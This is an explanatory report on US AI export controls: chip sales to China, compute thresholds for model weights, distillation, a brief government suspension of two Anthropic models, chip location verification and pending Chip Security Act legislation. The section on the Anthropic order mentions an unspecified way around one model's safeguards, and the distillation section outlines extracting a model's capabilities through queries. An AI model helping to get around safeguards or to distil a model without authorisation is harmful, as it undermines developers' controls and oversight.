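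The case for denial depends on how scarce computing power is in China. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000. If those figures are roughly right, even modest imports would add noticeably to China's supply. The military argument is that a cluster sold for a commercial chatbot can also support targeting, surveillance or cyberattacks. Nvidia says that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but commercial buyers might later use them in these ways.

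Sales of the H200 have so far given little support to either side's larger claims. Nvidia reported that sales of the chip in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), so China gained little computing power from them. Feith suspects that Beijing discouraged purchases, perhaps to make Chinese laboratories use Huawei's chips. If so, the dependence argument is weak, because a government determined to avoid American suppliers will not come to depend on them just because Washington permits the sales. The argument for denial holds up better, at least while China's own production remains so low, but it supports delay more than permanent exclusion.

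### From chips to models

The House made the first attempt to settle when, if ever, export controls should cover AI systems themselves. On May 8, 2024, a week before the roadmap appeared, Michael McCaul and colleagues introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have given Commerce express authority to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security, and to require licenses when Americans help foreigners develop them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

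In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to create a new control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers have not published them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts the threshold at "10^26 or more" training operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used that number to decide which developers must report to the government, so the threshold predates the roadmap.

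Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined that announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the regulation was still legally in effect a year later, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS did not formally repeal the control on weights until the November 2026 rule.

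### What 10^26 operations means

Developers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

Training a model with 1 trillion weights, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations. That is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) pointed out that later training counts too. Fine-tuning on another 2 trillion tokens would add 1.2 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The developer would then have needed a license to send the weights abroad.

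An H200 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, 50,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days, while the 760 or so that a data center may provide under the November 2026 rule would need more than ten years. A single data center within the rental limit therefore could not practically train a model at this scale, but it could train smaller models and run existing ones.

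Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of what the finished model can do. Better algorithms and cleaner data let later developers match an older model with fewer operations. Many large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the count considerably. A model can become more capable after training if its operator lets it work longer on each problem. A developer can also use 10^26 operations inefficiently and get a mediocre model that still needs a license. As computing became cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary models, and it might miss a small model with a dangerous specialty.

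### Downloadable models and distillation

Export controls on model weights work only while the weights are private. They can stop a company from installing a closed model in a foreign data center without adequate security, and they give prosecutors an additional charge if an employee sends the weights abroad. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the government cannot recall the copies. The January 2025 rule therefore did not control open models. It also could not have covered models that Chinese companies trained and released themselves.

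Distillation is another way around the control. A competitor sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The original weights never leave the developer's servers, so a license requirement for exporting them does not apply. The competitor also avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce such answers, which is one reason its model is more capable than expected from its training compute.

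Feith calls unauthorized distillation mass theft of intellectual property and complains that by June 2026 the administration had published a memo about it but taken no action. He supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, under which the government would identify foreign actors that extract models' capabilities and share information about the threat with American developers. This approach suits the problem better than a control on weights, because developers can detect suspicious accounts and close them. Developers would still find it hard to distinguish a distiller who spreads questions over thousands of accounts from ordinary customers.

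### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce went beyond controlling model weights and restricted who could use a model. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law allows this because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

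The government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Just Security thought the order was most likely issued through an "is informed" letter and called its breadth unprecedented. It also reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in February.

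Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access by July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Bove (2026) adds that, according to Lutnick, the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Neither explanation includes a test that other developers could apply to their own models.

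The episode weakens the argument that BIS needed the ENFORCE Act before it could act against a model, but it strengthens the roadmap's case for a framework. A secret letter is fast, which matters if a model gives attackers a new weapon, but outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the shutdown. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

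### Treating a model like a nuclear secret

In its most drastic proposal, the roadmap asked Senate committees to decide when an AI system would pose such a grave risk in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, the way the Energy Department classifies Restricted Data.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data by subject, whereas ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. The subjects are the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Information on those subjects is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help, unless officials have declassified it. People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. Disclosing it with intent to harm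 the United States is a crime that can carry a life sentence.

Classification would restrict an AI company much more than a license requirement would. Export controls still let a developer sell to Americans at home, but classification would end all public access. The company would have to keep the weights on government-approved systems and let only cleared staff work on them, which would exclude most foreign researchers. Publishing a paper about the model's design could become an offense. Classification would, however, let the government require protection against theft inside the United States, where export controls do comparatively little.

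The nuclear comparison fails partly because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training and testing it, whereas a physicist can tell from the subject that a bomb design is Restricted Data. Committees would have to specify which test results trigger secrecy and who handles the weights in the meantime. The comparison also fails because the same model may write contracts and find security flaws for thousands of businesses. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a partial precedent for such mixed uses, because it let private companies obtain permits to use restricted information for civilian reactors.

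Courts might also object. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows secrecy rules to cover privately developed knowledge. An AI developer could raise the same question about its research papers, and perhaps about its model weights.

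## Security mechanisms on chips and the chip bills in Congress

The roadmap asked committees to examine the feasibility of on-chip security mechanisms. These are hardware, software or firmware (the basic software stored on a device) that help verify a chip's location or limit what its owner can do with it.

Two think tanks published studies of on-chip security mechanisms four months before the roadmap. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a CNAS report, pointed out that leading AI chips already had many of the necessary features, though engineers would still have to harden them against tampering by a determined owner. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a RAND Corporation paper, examined two designs. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working unless its owner kept renewing a license. A "fixed set" would let a chip exchange data at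 high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small orders into one large cluster.

The senators cited neither study. Congress has since focused on a less ambitious idea, location verification, which means checking that an exported chip is where it is licensed to be.

### Evidence of smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), another CNAS report, used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth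 of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington blocked sales of the H20. This figure is a minimum because reporters can see only part of a black market.

Criminal cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes, though prosecutors still have to prove them. The Justice Department has investigated alleged rings that moved more than $160 million in Nvidia chips, according to Vietnam Star. In March 2026, a grand jury indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, in a case involving about $2.5 billion. If each chip cost around $50,000, including its share of the server, that sum would pay for some 50,000 chips, more than a third of the CNAS median for 2024.

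Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The remaining disagreement is about how much smuggling occurs and what would stop it.

### How a chip can show where it is

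The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server checks the signature. If it is valid, the reply came from something that holds that chip's key, and the chip could not have prepared the reply in advance.
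4. The server notes how much time passed between the challenge and the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time caps the distance:

*d ≤ ct/2*

Here *d* is the distance between server and chip, *c* is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometers a second) and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula halves the result because the signal travels out and back.

Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from it 5 milliseconds after sending a signal. Light travels about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a smuggler there could delay the reply but could not make it arrive in less than 17 milliseconds. In practice the minimum would be higher, because light in optical fiber travels at only about two-thirds of its speed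 in a vacuum.

For the same reason, a slow reply proves very little. The chip may be in China, but a congested network, an indirect cable route or a busy chip can also cause the delay. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. Operators can narrow the area by using several servers, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

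Even then, the location is approximate. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers. By the formula above, that accuracy requires a reply within about 0.2 milliseconds, so the server has to be close to the chip. In the Singapore example, the circle also includes Kuala Lumpur, so the check could not show whether someone had moved the chip to Malaysia. It would still show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is what the American government most wants to know.

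A more serious limitation is that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore would pass every location check, so the method does little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The check also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler gains nothing by placing a computer in Singapore that forwards each challenge to Shenzhen, because forwarding adds travel time, which the server measures. But if the smuggler extracts the key, the computer in Singapore can answer by itself while the chip works in China. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip, so regulators would have to keep a list of chips that should be answering and investigate any that stop.

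The largest use of such checks on real chips is Nvidia's own. The company introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data center processors. It combines data from the servers with communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. BIS uses the resulting records in its audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

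This experience suggests that the software can run at large scale. It is weaker evidence that the software would catch smugglers, because customers who volunteer for tracking have little reason to deceive it. No outside party has checked Nvidia's figures, and the company has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a customer who declines. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That leaves out the older H200, the most advanced chip the administration has let Nvidia sell to China.

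### Audits and mechanisms that limit use

Unlike signal-delay checks, on-site audits let an inspector match serial numbers against a license, look for missing machines and ask to see customer records. But inspections are slow and expensive, and BIS has few officers abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) argues that inspections must also happen at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, because operators could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The two methods complement each other, since automatic checks can run every day and direct the few inspectors to sites where chips have stopped responding.

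Mechanisms that limit use would go further than location checks. A "kill switch" would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. In principle, these could make a smuggled chip worthless even if no inspector found it. But errors could do much more harm than the false alarms a faulty location check produces. An error in a kill switch could shut down a lawful customer's data center, and a hacker or hostile government that gained control of the switch could do so deliberately.

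### Three texts of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who did not help write the roadmap, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House backed a companion bill. Cotton's bill went well beyond the roadmap's recommendations because it would have made the Commerce Department require location verification without waiting for committees to study its feasibility.

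Later drafts gave the industry more time and more choice:

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft for the NDAA | March 2026 House committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to act | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What exporters must be able to verify | Location of the chip | Location of the chip | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
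| Methods | Mechanisms fitted to the product | Audits, certification by American operators, signal-delay checks or others that Commerce accepts | Several methods, including audits |

The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let an American cloud company certify that it still had secure control of its chips abroad and could account for all of them. The draft did not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or location hardware, but it did not forbid them either. License holders would have had to promptly tell BIS about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

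The same draft would have allowed Commerce to record each chip's location and current user. This resembles the registry Malo Bourgon had proposed to the senators, but the idea may not have come from him, since it would probably occur to anyone who wanted to trace smuggled goods.

By March 2026 the requirement had loosened further. Rehman quotes the committee's text, which calls for "reliable verification" of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. Commerce would choose among the permitted methods. If it chose periodic audits, an exporter could comply with the Chip Security Act without any security mechanism on the chip.

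The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but some other accounts give a tally of 42 to 0, which a voice vote would not produce. Neither account suggests much opposition on the committee.

### Security, cost and lost sales

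Nvidia has objected most strongly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a good argument against mechanisms that limit use, but a much weaker one against signal-delay checks, which request a signature from a chip and give the server no control over it. The checks still carry some risk, because added software can contain flaws and spies would value a list of where the world's best AI chips are. These risks justify testing the software and protecting the records, but they do not rule out the checks.

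Nvidia and other companies in a trade group had also said that tracking technology was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), an article in a Saudi business newspaper. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sponsored the House bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Less than three weeks after that report, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement, which makes the public objection hard to sustain for its newest chips.

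The cost of these mechanisms is harder to judge. Signal-delay checks need trusted servers, software and staff to follow up on alarms, but they require no new hardware on chips that can already sign messages. Audits need little technology but a lot of labor. The July draft would have required Commerce to estimate the cost of any stronger mechanisms and their effect on a chip's performance before mandating them.

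Opponents also fear losing customers. Tiahrt, who wants the defense act to pass without chip controls, warns of harm to the American chip industry. Chinese officials have cautioned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips, and foreign buyers who dislike American monitoring might turn to Huawei. Supporters reply that verification could increase lawful sales, because Washington could approve larger and faster shipments to partner countries if it trusted that the chips would stay there. The July draft endorsed that idea but did not require Commerce to loosen any license, so until Commerce does, buyers would bear the burden of verification without a guaranteed benefit.

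The July draft made one concession to concerns about competition. Commerce would have had to compare foreign chips with American ones each year. If foreign rivals were undermining the law, Commerce could have extended American controls to foreign-made chips. If that failed, it could have waived the tracking requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 package

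Congress had already tried to use the annual National Defense Authorization Act to control chip sales. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have required Nvidia and its competitors to offer advanced chips to American companies before exporting them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 defense act, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final law. A month later, BIS included a similar protection for American buyers in its H200 rule.

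For fiscal 2027, supporters assembled a broader package of three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, also sponsored by Banks, would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers.
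- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, especially those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allies, who would have 150 days to align their export controls. After that the administration would have to apply American controls to foreign companies.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad.

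Each bill covers a gap that the others leave. Tracking helps find smuggled chips but does not stop a sale that the administration has licensed, and a ban on sales matters less if China can buy the machines to make equivalent chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three chip bills by July 2026, when the Senate's managers included them in a package of amendments to the defense bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the negotiators had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of its price and the Iran war, not the chip measures. The Chinese embassy condemned the measures as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global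 supply chains* (2026).

Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that support for the bills grew in November after a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage led Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters a consensus was developing. The bills were well advanced by then, so although the scandal can explain their momentum, the Super Micro case and the administration's decision to sell H200s to China better explain their origin.

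The roadmap's authors have had a smaller visible role. Schumer, now minority leader, joined other Democrats in September to press President Trump about his dealings with Xi Jinping, during a debate over export controls that Roll Call covered. Rounds sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls and questioned Huang, the only witness, at its December 3 hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Neither fact connects the package to the roadmap, which did not propose a sales ban or a rule for allies' chipmaking equipment.

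Shortly before that hearing began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to include all three bills in the final defense act. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told reporters that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Al-Eqtisadiah describes the final changes as minor. The main one softens the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier text would have banned the work outright. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China this year. Nvidia has less to lose in the short run, because it has stopped selling the H200 there and told investors to expect no Chinese revenue.

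As of July, the White House had taken no public position on the bills. Trump has since repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips from China, which is consistent with the sales ban. He has more reason to resist the 30-day review, because it would let Congress overrule his administration's licensing decisions. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign anyway because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). That is likely but not certain, given that Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense act in December 2020 and Congress had to override him.

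As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text but expected to publish it within days. Both chambers still had to pass it. If the Chip Security Act becomes law with the House committee's deadline, Commerce will have until late 2027 to require any checks.
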